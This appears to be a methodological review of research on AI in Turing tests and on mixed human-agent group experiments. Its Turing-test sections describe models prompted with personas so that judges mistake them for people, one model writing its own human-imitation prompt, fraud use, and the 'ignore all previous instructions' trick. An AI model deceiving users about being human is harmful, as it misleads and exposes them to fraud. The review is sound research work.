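Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. Jones and Bergen counted this as a pass, which makes sense if the standard is chance. But the judges recognised real people 67% of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. If half of their partners had been people and half GPT-4, they would have been right 56.5% of the time, the average of 67% for people and 46% for GPT-4.

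Fifty per cent is a poor standard here because judges can answer "human" as often as they like. Suppose that trusting judges call 80% of their partners human, whether the partner is a person or a machine. Both then score 80%, so the judges have not told them apart. If suspicious judges call only 30% of their partners human, even a perfect imitation would score 30%. Comparing the machine's score with the score for real people corrects for this bias.

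That rate also changes over time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* argues that people are easy to recognise when machines are poor, and that judges are likely to doubt real people more as machines improve. Human data from an old test is therefore a bad baseline for a new model. In that study of 855 games, the best GPT-4 prompt was judged human 49.7% of the time, and people 66%. *Who are you?* also describes a much larger two-party game, in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when it was a bot.

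In the three-party form, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time, knowing that there is one of each, and has to pick the human. A general tendency to answer "human" no longer affects the result, and a judge who guesses will be right 50% of the time. The judge can also compare the machine with a real person instead of a mental image of one, which probably makes the test harder for the machine.

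But the two scores now always add up to 100%, so a machine can do well because the person did badly. A bored human witness (a person the judges question) who types one-word answers raises the machine's score. The instructions and incentives given to witnesses therefore matter a great deal.

### GPT-4.5 against students and online workers

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported two three-party experiments, one with 126 psychology students and one with 158 workers on Prolific. They preregistered both, which means that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants took turns as judge and witness, and judges had up to five minutes to exchange text messages with both witnesses on a split screen. The published version, Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added an experiment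 with 15-minute conversations. The figures below show how often judges picked the AI system as the human:

| AI system | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
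| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |

Over both five-minute experiments, judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona 73% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona 56%, ELIZA 23% and GPT-4o 21%.

A system passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. This is easier to achieve with little data, as with other findings of "no significant difference". LLaMa-3.1 won 49 of its 108 games against students, so its true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 55%. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games on Prolific, and this 42% also counted as indistinguishable from chance.

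Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to deal with this problem. Judges who were only guessing would have picked it as the human half the time, so its low scores show that the judges could detect a poor imitation. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't depend on this check, because judges in both groups picked it significantly more than 50% of the time.

The students were better judges than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask each other about things they had in common, such as campus lunch spots or the latest slang. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students most of the time.

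### What the persona prompt changes

Even without the persona, the prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the instructions for human participants, recent news, and facts that participants would have in common, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added the character of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

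Jones and Bergen assigned AI systems to judges at random, so their results are good evidence that adding a character to the prompt caused judges to take the systems for human more often. The character raised GPT-4.5's overall rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa-3.1's from 38% to 56%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

The researchers had picked this prompt and these models as the best from an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. Choosing a winner this way usually exaggerates its score, but they then tested the winner on new participants, which removes that bias. The machines still had the best script the researchers could find. The human witnesses also had to convince the judge that they were human, but nobody gave them a script or told them to play a character. Jones and Bergen accept that people might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they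 too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

This difference in instructions undermines the claim that GPT-4.5 is better than people at seeming human. Researchers could test that claim by coaching a randomly chosen half of the human witnesses and seeing whether their scores rise. The difference does not undermine the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for a person in a short chat, because ordinary people online get no coaching in how to seem human, and anyone who wants to deceive them can choose the best prompt.

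### Is five minutes too short?

Jones and Bergen mention two earlier three-party tests in which judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time. In one, Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit and tried to follow Turing's instructions closely. Only one participant misidentified the model, GPT-4-Turbo. This might suggest that judges can identify the machine if they have enough time.

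But the two studies differed in several other ways:

- GPT-4-Turbo was older than any of the language models that Jones and Bergen tested.
- The prompts were different, and Jones and Bergen had selected theirs for its success.
- The participants came from different groups, and the gap between students and Prolific workers shows that this matters.
- The procedures were different, since Turing left many details open and researchers disagree about how to fill them in.

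The first two differences might be enough to explain the results. Even with a five-minute limit, judges picked GPT-4o without a persona as the human only 21% of the time.

The 15-minute experiment is a better test of the time limit, because Jones and Bergen kept the persona prompt and again recruited on Prolific. Judges had to use the full 15 minutes, and the typical conversation had 22 messages instead of 8. GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 both passed. GPT-5's 59% is lower than GPT-4.5's earlier 76%, but both the model and the time limit had changed. Only LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA were tested at both lengths. LLaMa-3.1 fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could be due to chance. Longer conversations may help judges somewhat, but 15 minutes was not enough for them to identify the machine reliably.

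Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and set no time limit. They expected the model to fail because there is less Finnish text than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, the final judgement was right in 17 (47%), wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model passed by the researchers' preregistered standard.

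So an unlimited conversation does not guarantee that judges will identify the machine. But the Finnish judges asked only about five questions each on average. Counting the answers, that makes about ten messages, close to the eight in Jones and Bergen's short conversations. The number of questions may be a better measure than the number of minutes of how much opportunity a judge had to identify the machine.

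The sample of 36 games is also very small. Excluding undecided games, judges were right 52% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 67%. Judges who could identify the model two times out of three might well have produced this result. The study didn't include a weak system like ELIZA to check whether these judges could detect a poor imitation.

Two other conditions probably mattered. Segersven and Henttonen told the model to roughly match the length of each human answer, which removed a common clue. They also gave it a short description of the experiment and let it write its own persona prompt. The prompt included instructions to use incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency, and to avoid lists and constant friendly approval. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen had suggested that models can appear human but may be less able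 to work out what this requires. The newer model worked it out well enough to pass, although the researchers had told it that the aim was to imitate a person.

### How judges decide

The Finnish judges gave a reason after every answer, and these reasons show how some judges reached the wrong conclusion. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The first witness, using casual spelling and leaving out a comma, said not to worry so much about what others think. The second recommended starting exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge concluded from the casual style that the first witness was human, but it was the model.

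Judges often mistook colloquial language for a sign of a human author. They cited it in 23 cases, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Judges who expected a machine to write formally would have done better to ignore style. In earlier versions of the game, played only by people, language had been the best clue for exposing an outsider. Judges of machines did better with questions about personal experience or the known weaknesses of language models.

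In Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiments, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few judges did either, and those who did may have been more skilled in general. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so verdicts depended on judges' expectations of machines as well as of people.

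### Spoken conversation

Typed messages hide the voice, as Turing intended. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Volunteers had short recorded conversations with the systems, and 397 people then listened and judged whether one of the speakers was human. They judged the systems to be human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese.

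Li and colleagues describe a rate above 50% as a sign that listeners can't tell a system from a person. That standard is too lenient when listeners hear one speaker at a time, because a system at 55% in English would be 32 points below people. Every system scored far below both 50% and the human rate, so the choice of standard doesn't change these results.

The listeners did not talk to the systems. In text-based tests, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues found in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans* that people who only read a transcript were less accurate than judges who had taken part in the conversation. If the same is true of speech, using recordings should have helped the machines. The machines still failed, even though Li and colleagues also made them harder to detect by removing recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI, leaving out many human conversations with interruptions,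 and evening out the pauses.

The test may have put the machines at a disadvantage, because some of the human conversations came from existing collections and listeners might have noticed differences in how they were recorded. The researchers reduced this problem by matching the volume and recording new human conversations with the same opening lines. Listeners' ratings suggest that the systems' main weakness was delivery, such as rhythm, emotion and the lack of hesitation. The systems came close to people in logic and in remembering what had been said. They are now old, so newer ones may do better.

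### Everyone as judge and witness

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) used both people and models as chat participants and judges. Seventeen people and 19 agents running on small open models joined anonymous chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Everyone then said which of the others were human. People's accuracy was 0.721 and the agents' was 0.469.

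The meaning of these figures is unclear. Di Maio and colleagues say that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. With three other members there are eight possible answers, so guessing would score 0.125, and the agents' 0.469 would be nearly four times what guessing would score. But they also describe the agents as poor judges who answered "human" too often. That description fits better if the figure is the share of correct verdicts on individual members, where guessing would score 0.5. On either reading, people were better judges than these agents.

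People and agents received the same messages and questions, but the conditions were not equivalent, because a person typing on a phone can write much less in three minutes than a model can. Agents sent about three and a half times as many messages as people, and each message was more than three times as long. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes. Judges may have succeeded partly by noticing who typed quickly and with few mistakes. Limiting the number of messages, and their length as the Finnish test did, would show how much this helped them. The members of a room of four may also change their behaviour in response to each other, which further complicates the comparison.

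### What it means to be indistinguishable

A judge may fail to tell a person from a machine because their answers do not differ, or because the judge misses the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, measured separately whether the answers differed and whether judges noticed. They collected written answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, and showed pairs of answers, one human and one AI, to more than 3,800 human judges.

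GPT-5's answers still differed detectably from people's, but human judges made little use of the differences. A simple statistical model, using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, correctly identified whether a person or the machine had written the text 98.3% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. Human judges beat chance with both but did much worse with GPT-5. When they had to pick the human answer, their sensitivity, on a scale where 0 means guessing, was 1.10 with GPT-4 and 0.27 with GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 on the same task when it acted as the judge.

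The wording of the question also mattered. Human judges did better with GPT-5's answers, scoring 0.77, when they had to pick the AI's answer instead of the human's, even though each pair had one of each and identifying either answer also identified the other. Jones and Bergen asked their judges to pick the human, and it would be worth checking whether judges of live conversations also do better when they look for the machine.

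GPT-4.5's 73% is evidence that its conversations differed from the average participant's, because otherwise judges would have picked it as the human half the time. Someone who reversed every verdict would have correctly identified the machine in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also seem more human than others, and that a successful machine only has to seem more human than most of the people it meets. This is reasonable, but it means that GPT-4.5 won by fitting the judges' idea of a person better than the human participants did.

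Passing is also weak evidence of ability. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, though it can do far more. Jones and Bergen found that judges were often right when they took ignorance as a sign of a human, so a display of knowledge can count against a machine. People can fail such tests too. Segersven and Henttonen cite earlier research in which second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns, which does not mean they were less intelligent. In another test, a language model got the slang and facts of rock climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

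Passing a Turing test shows that particular judges could not reliably pick out the machine under particular conditions. It does not show that the machine works as a person does, since Block's conversation machine could pass by looking up its replies. For some practical purposes, a pass is enough. A fraudster posing as a stranger online needs only to get through a short chat with someone who has had no practice at spotting machines, and Jones and Bergen's experiments come close to testing that. They did not test whether practice with feedback would make people harder to fool.

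## Groups of people, groups of agents, and mixed groups

A witness in a three-party Turing test can win because the other witness did badly. In many other tasks, participants affect each other more directly, as when drivers react to traffic or debaters to arguments. Many studies of such tasks still put people in one group and AI agents in another, so they measure how each behaves among its own kind.

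Comparing a group of people with a separate group of agents creates two problems. First, differences in date, recruitment, incentives or interface can confound the comparison, though closer matching reduces this risk. Second, even under perfectly matched conditions, averaging the two groups' results may not predict what a mixed group will do, because people may behave differently once agents join them, and agents may behave differently among people.

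### A game with two roads

Both problems arise in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, an experiment by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari with a simple traffic game. Each morning, every player chooses between two identical roads without seeing what the others choose. If n of the N players take a road, the trip on it lasts

20 + 80n/N minutes.

A nearly empty road takes about 20 minutes, a road with half of the players takes 60, and a road with all of them takes 100. If a share p of the players takes one road, the average trip lasts

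p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

This average is lowest, at 60 minutes, when the players split evenly. If 15 of 20 players take the same road, they need 80 minutes and the other five need 40, so the average is 70.

Ezaki and colleagues first ran the game with groups of 50 agents, all using GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. Each agent saw its own last five trips, and all of them got the same daily message. The message had a large effect on the typical travel time:

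| Daily message | Minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

Without a message, almost all the agents changed roads every morning and crowded the road that had just been empty. With the warning, about 96% of them stayed on the same crowded road, apparently because they expected others to leave it. When 47 of 50 agents share a road, each needs 95 minutes, and any one of them could cut its own time to 26 minutes by switching alone, but they rarely did. All ten groups that got the warning were still stuck after 100 rounds.

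People did much better with the same warning. In six all-human rooms of 20 players, the average trip lasted 62 minutes, compared with 96 for groups of 20 agents. But 20 players would also average 62 minutes if each chose a road by coin toss every morning, so the human result may not reflect any skill at coordinating. Some people nearly always took the recommended road and others nearly always avoided it. On average, people took it 51% of the time. The agents took it 3% of the time, and 98 out of 100 agents took it on fewer than a tenth of the mornings.

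The groups behind the 34-minute gap differed in more ways than being human or machine. They played at different times. People had 10 to 15 seconds for each choice and could earn a bonus of up to £2 for short trips, while the agents had no money at stake. Only the agents were asked to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the recommended road. Every agent got that request, so it cannot by itself explain why adding the warning made the agents so much slower, but it could account for some of the gap between agents and people.

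The agents' 96-minute result also depends on the model, its settings and its instructions. With some reasoning switched on, groups of 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning and did not get stuck. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more when warned, but the warning added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their trips, respectively. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck even without the warning.

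### When people and agents share the roads

Ezaki and colleagues then ran 24 mixed rooms of 20 players, all with the tip and the warning. Eight rooms had 5 agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. To see what the separate groups would lead us to expect, suppose that people go on taking the recommended road 51% of the time and agents 3%. With 5 people and 15 agents, the share of players on that road would be

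(5 × 0.51 + 15 × 0.03) / 20 = 0.15

An even split would put half of the players there, so the predicted imbalance is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. On this measure, 0 means an even split and 0.5 means that everyone is on the same road. The same calculation gives the other predictions in this table, which also shows the average trip in minutes:

| Agents | Predicted imbalance | Observed imbalance | People's trip | Agents' trip | Whole room |
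|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The predictions were too high because people changed their behaviour. The agents still almost never took the recommended road, but people took it 65% of the time with 5 agents in the room, 83% with 10 and 91% with 15. In the rooms with 15 agents, this share rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten.

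People probably learned from their own travel times. In the mixed rooms, they switched roads 73% of the time after a slow trip and 22% after a fast one. In the all-human rooms with the warning, the rates were almost equal, at 47% and 43%. People in the mixed rooms didn't need an accurate idea of how many players were AI. When asked afterwards, they guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average, although the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%.

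With 15 agents, people could not have balanced the roads however well they played. If all the agents take one road, the imbalance is at least 0.25, and people kept it very close to that. Fifteen players on one road need 80 minutes and five on the other need 40, and the observed averages were 80 for agents and 44 for people. The room's average of 71 minutes is better than the roughly 80 that fixed behaviour implies, but it does not show that the agents' trips were nearly twice as long as the people's. If agents like these were driving for customers, those customers would have the longer trips.

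These rooms have weaknesses too. The researchers filled the rooms that needed the most people first, so the number of agents in a room was associated with when its human players arrived. They also completed six of the 24 rooms on later days, after seeing earlier results. People in the mixed rooms knew that some players were AI, while people in the all-human rooms knew that everyone was human. This knowledge cannot explain why people took the recommended road more often with 15 agents than with 5, because all the mixed rooms got the same notice. Arrival order might explain part of that difference, but it is hard to see how it could explain the change within a session.

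### Similar averages from different behaviour

A cheaper and more common approach is to run a group of agents and compare the results with published data from a group of people. As with accuracy on pictures, the two groups can have the same average but behave differently.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used data from a large experiment in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two neighbours who cooperate earn 7 points each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 10 and the cooperator gets nothing, while two defectors both get nothing. The researchers put language models in the same networks. In the regular network, every player had about four neighbours, and in the uneven one, players had between 2 and 16. Some versions kept the same neighbours throughout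 and others reshuffled them every round. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets:

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, fixed | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Regular, reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

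The average cooperation rates of people and agents differ by 4 to 9 points, and in both populations cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. The spreads differ much more. If cooperation rates followed a bell curve, about two thirds of people in the regular fixed network would fall between 20% and 54%, and about two thirds of agents would fall between 22% and 36%. The uneven fixed network is an exception, perhaps because agents in different parts of it had different experiences.

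Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 from nine models because its overall level of cooperation in the regular network was closest to the human one. The similar averages partly reflect that choice, and the other models produced very different levels. The spread is a better test than the average because the model was not chosen for it. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, fluctuations in cooperation in the fixed networks matched the human data more closely, but the agents still responded to their neighbours' choices differently from people.

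A group of agents can also match people's results by a different process. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which each player submits a number and the group tries to make the sum equal a hidden target. Players cannot talk. After each round, they all learn whether the sum was too high or too low, and in half of the games they also learn by how much. The targets and group sizes, from 2 to 17 players, match those in human data from 2011.

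In groups of four to seven with exact feedback, people needed 8.7 rounds on average and DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 8.4 when it reasoned before answering. In groups of two or three who learned only "too high" or "too low", the model needed 6.7 rounds and people needed 9.3. Both figures count an unsolved game as 15 rounds, the maximum. By these scores alone, the model coordinates about as well as people do.

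The game is difficult because every player is told about the same error. If the sum is 30 too low and three players each add 30, it becomes 60 too high. Human groups tended to correct too little and groups of models too much. Averaged over group sizes, human groups corrected about 77% of an error and groups of models 139%, so for a sum 30 too low, the people would add about 23 in total and the models about 42. It also helps if some players keep their number fixed and let others adjust. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game with exact feedback, and no agent in any condition did. Human groups usually improved from one game to the next, while most groups of models did not.

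The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may have learned not to overreact. Maini and colleagues suggest that in a mixed group, the models' overreaction might complement people's caution. Like the predicted imbalances on the two roads, this prediction is based on separate groups. It also assumes that people and models don't adapt to each other, so testing it would require a mixed group.

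### Adding mixed groups to the design

*Human-Agent Coordination in a Group Formation Game* (Takko, Monsivais and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with all-human, mixed and all-agent groups. Thirty players in three coloured teams occupied positions in a network and tried to gather their team by swapping places with neighbours. The agents followed a simple formula fitted to people's choices in an earlier version of the game, and were not language models.

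The all-human groups earned the maximum points in every game, and the mixed groups did worse than both the all-human groups and the simulated all-agent ones. If people and agents had behaved in mixed groups as they did in separate ones, we would expect the mixed groups to score between the other two. Mixed groups also made more requests to swap places, averaging 90 and 86 in the two kinds of mixed game, compared with 61 in both all-human and all-agent games. People may have made fewer requests in all-human games partly because those games ended as soon as everyone had the maximum points.

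Other features of the design could also explain the mixed groups' poor results. Takko and colleagues ran only 13 games with people, and the all-human games always came first, so the players may have been tired by the time agents joined. The agents' goal also differed from the people's. Their formula came from a game that rewarded complete teams, while people now earned points for reaching certain team sizes, and the agents kept breaking up clusters that were already worth points. The experiment shows that results from separate groups can be a poor guide to how a mixed group will perform, but the mismatched goals may have caused much of the poor performance.

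The debate study of Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, used agents based on GPT-4 and Llama 2. Six players spent an hour in private text conversations about which diet best combines nutrition with concern for the climate, and earned points for changing others' minds and for ending up in the majority. There were 10 all-human games, 10 all-agent games and 17 mixed ones, and the human players learned only at the end whether agents had taken part. The counts in the paper give these shares of conversations after which a player changed opinion:

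| Who could change opinion | Talking to | Separate games | Mixed games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 13% | 16% |
| Person | Agent | | 3% |
| Agent | Agent | 20% | 26% |
| Agent | Person | | 32% |

Results from the separate games suggest that agents change their minds somewhat more readily than people. When agents and people talked to each other, agents changed their minds about ten times as often (32% versus 3%). The separate games could not have shown this, because persuasion depends on both the speaker and the listener.

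Some of the agents' openness came from their design, because Flamino and colleagues gave each agent one of three levels of stubbornness, including "suggestible". The kind of game played depended partly on how many students signed up, so all-human and mixed games may have attracted different people. This possible difference does not affect the contrast between 3% and 32%, because both figures come from the same conversations. The models are very old, and current ones may persuade people far better.

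Current research also includes studies with several different shares of agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 describe an abstract shape in one sentence. Players met a new partner in each of 40 rounds, and earned more when their two descriptions were similar. A program then measured how similar the group's final descriptions were, on a scale where identical ones score 1:

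| Share of agents | Final similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

Agreement was lowest in groups where neither people nor agents were a small minority. The two groups with the strongest agreement settled on different kinds of description. The final descriptions in the group with few agents compared the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while those in the group with 75% agents listed triangles and squares. Before any interaction, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's. When agents made up at least a third of a group, people moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape more than the agents moved towards theirs.

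The study had no all-agent group, so it cannot show whether the six people in the group with 75% agents made it behave differently from a group of agents alone. It also had only one group at each share of agents, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

### What agents do and what people know about them

When an agent joins a group, people may respond to what it does or to the knowledge that it is an agent. A mixed group whose members know about the agents differs from an all-human group in both respects, so comparing the two groups can't separate these effects. Researchers can separate them by keeping the agents the same and changing only what people know.

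Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, used a game about trust. In each round, a selector with 10 points asks two candidates a question. After they answer, the selector either keeps the points or gives them to one candidate, who receives triple the amount, 30 points, and decides how many to return. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o.

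The bots were better partners than the people. In the first study, where the game did not identify the bots, they returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for human candidates. The bots' answers were more than twice as long, so selectors could have recognised most of them by length alone. Even so, selectors chose bots 41% of the time and people 45%. They expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people, apparently because they attributed some of the bots' generosity to people and some of the people's meanness to bots.

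A second study randomly assigned participants to games with or without an icon that identified the bots. Everyone knew that some candidates might be bots, so the icons changed only whether selectors knew which ones they were. In the first two rounds with icons, selectors chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%. They did not expect bots to return less, so they seem to have disliked choosing a machine, or perhaps preferred to give the money to a person. By the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%.

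Disclosure harmed bots over the first two rounds but helped them in later rounds, so a study's conclusion would depend on which rounds it covered. The icons helped because they let selectors learn separately about people and bots. In a third study, which had 18 rounds, selectors eventually favoured bots even without icons, though in those games they also became more likely to keep their points.

Labels made much less difference in the public-goods game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026). In every group, three people and a simple program each received 100 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by half and the players shared it equally, so each token a player put in earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to that player. The researchers told some groups that the program was AI and others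 that it was human. They also varied whether the program gave everything, gave nothing or copied the group's previous average.

This design can separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of the program's behaviour, and neither was large. People contributed 0.4 tokens less on average when the program carried the label, with a 90% interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues counted differences within 5 tokens as equivalent, but had not set that margin before collecting the data. The program's behaviour also had no significant effect on people's contributions, even when it gave nothing.

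One likely reason is that players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the fourth player had done and had little basis for treating it differently. In the game with selectors and candidates, by contrast, people had to choose a particular partner and then saw what that partner returned. The two studies differed in many other ways, so it would be worth testing this explanation by showing individual contributions to some groups in the public-goods game. The fourth player was a program even when it was labelled human, so the public-goods study tests how people act when they believe a player is human, not how they act with a real fourth person. Nearly a fifth of the participants doubted what they had read about their group.

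A third approach is to ask people which partners they think are AI. Chen and colleagues did this after their description game and found that people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. The difference was about half a point on a five-point scale, after controlling for the description's length and its similarity to other descriptions. But the study did not randomly assign these beliefs, so a dull, mechanical description could have made people both suspect an AI and be less willing to adopt it, even if the belief itself had no effect. Randomly labelling the same descriptions as human or AI would test whether the belief has an effect.

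### Matching the design to the question

| Question | Groups to compare |
|---|---|
| How do people and agents behave among their own kind? | All-human and all-agent groups under matched conditions |
| What happens when they interact? | Mixed groups with different shares of agents, alongside both kinds of separate group |
| How much does the agents' behaviour matter? | Mixed groups in which agents follow different strategies and people know the same about them |
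| How much does knowing who is an agent matter? | Mixed groups with the same agents, identified in some groups and hidden in others |
| Does an agent affect the group differently from a person? | Groups in which either a person or an agent takes the same seat, with its identity hidden |

Researchers can randomly assign people to any of these groups and run the groups over the same days. This would remove timing and recruitment problems from every comparison between groups of people, or between people in all-human and mixed groups.

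Combining several of these designs need not require many more participants than current studies do. Suppose researchers use 20-player groups with 0, 5, 10 or 15 agents, and run each kind of mixed group both with and without identifying the agents. One set needs 20 people for the all-human group and 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 for each of the two series of mixed groups, or 80 in total. All-agent groups need no participants. Eight sets need 640 people, compared with the 480 whom Ezaki and colleagues recruited.

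### Counting groups instead of people

Suppose that early in the description game, one player writes that the shape looks like a rabbit. A partner copies the idea, others copy the partner, and by the last round all 24 players mention a rabbit. For a question about how groups turn out, such as whether they reach agreement, this is one observation rather than 24, because the players' descriptions are not independent. If the first player had written something else, the whole group might have ended up differently.

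Chen and colleagues report very small p-values for the differences between their groups, below 0.001 for the drop at 33.3% agents. But the number of participants they list for each share is exactly enough for one group of 24. Such p-values can show that these groups differed, but not that other groups with the same shares would differ similarly. Two more groups with a third of agents, which used the same model with extra instructions, also reached weak agreement, while a group with a smaller model reached agreement of 0.73. The drop is therefore probably not just chance variation in one group, at least for that model, but the results for the other shares still come from a single group each.

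In the public-goods game, 236 participants played in about 80 groups. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between individuals but not between groups, although people adjusted their contributions to what their own group had given. If average contributions within a group of three have a correlation of r, the uncertainty of a comparison between labels grows by a factor of √(1 + 2r). With r = 0.3, the interval for the effect of the AI label would widen from [−3.75, 2.95] to about [−4.6, 3.8], which is still inside the 5-token margin. With r = 0.5, it would be about [−5.1, 4.3], just outside the margin, and the result would no longer support the conclusion that the label hardly matters.

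Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting 15 groups per condition and comparing group averages. Researchers can also analyse individual choices with a statistical model that allows for differences between groups, as Flamino and colleagues did for changes of opinion.

Even groups may not be fully independent. Ezaki and colleagues arranged their mixed rooms in eight sets, with one room per set for each number of agents tested. In all eight sets, imbalance was greater with 15 agents than with 5. If the sets were independent and each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, or 0.004. But participants for some sets were recruited from the same pool at the same time. If each pair of sets scheduled for recruitment together is counted as one unit, there are four units and the chance is 1 in 16, or 0.06. If all sets linked by any shared recruitment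 period are counted as one unit, there are two units and the chance is 1 in 4.

These calculations do not cast much doubt on the main result, because every room with 15 agents was more unbalanced than every room with fewer, and 15 agents on one road make imbalance unavoidable. They matter more for small effects. To detect one, a researcher has to recruit more groups on more occasions, since adding people to the same few groups improves precision only for those groups.
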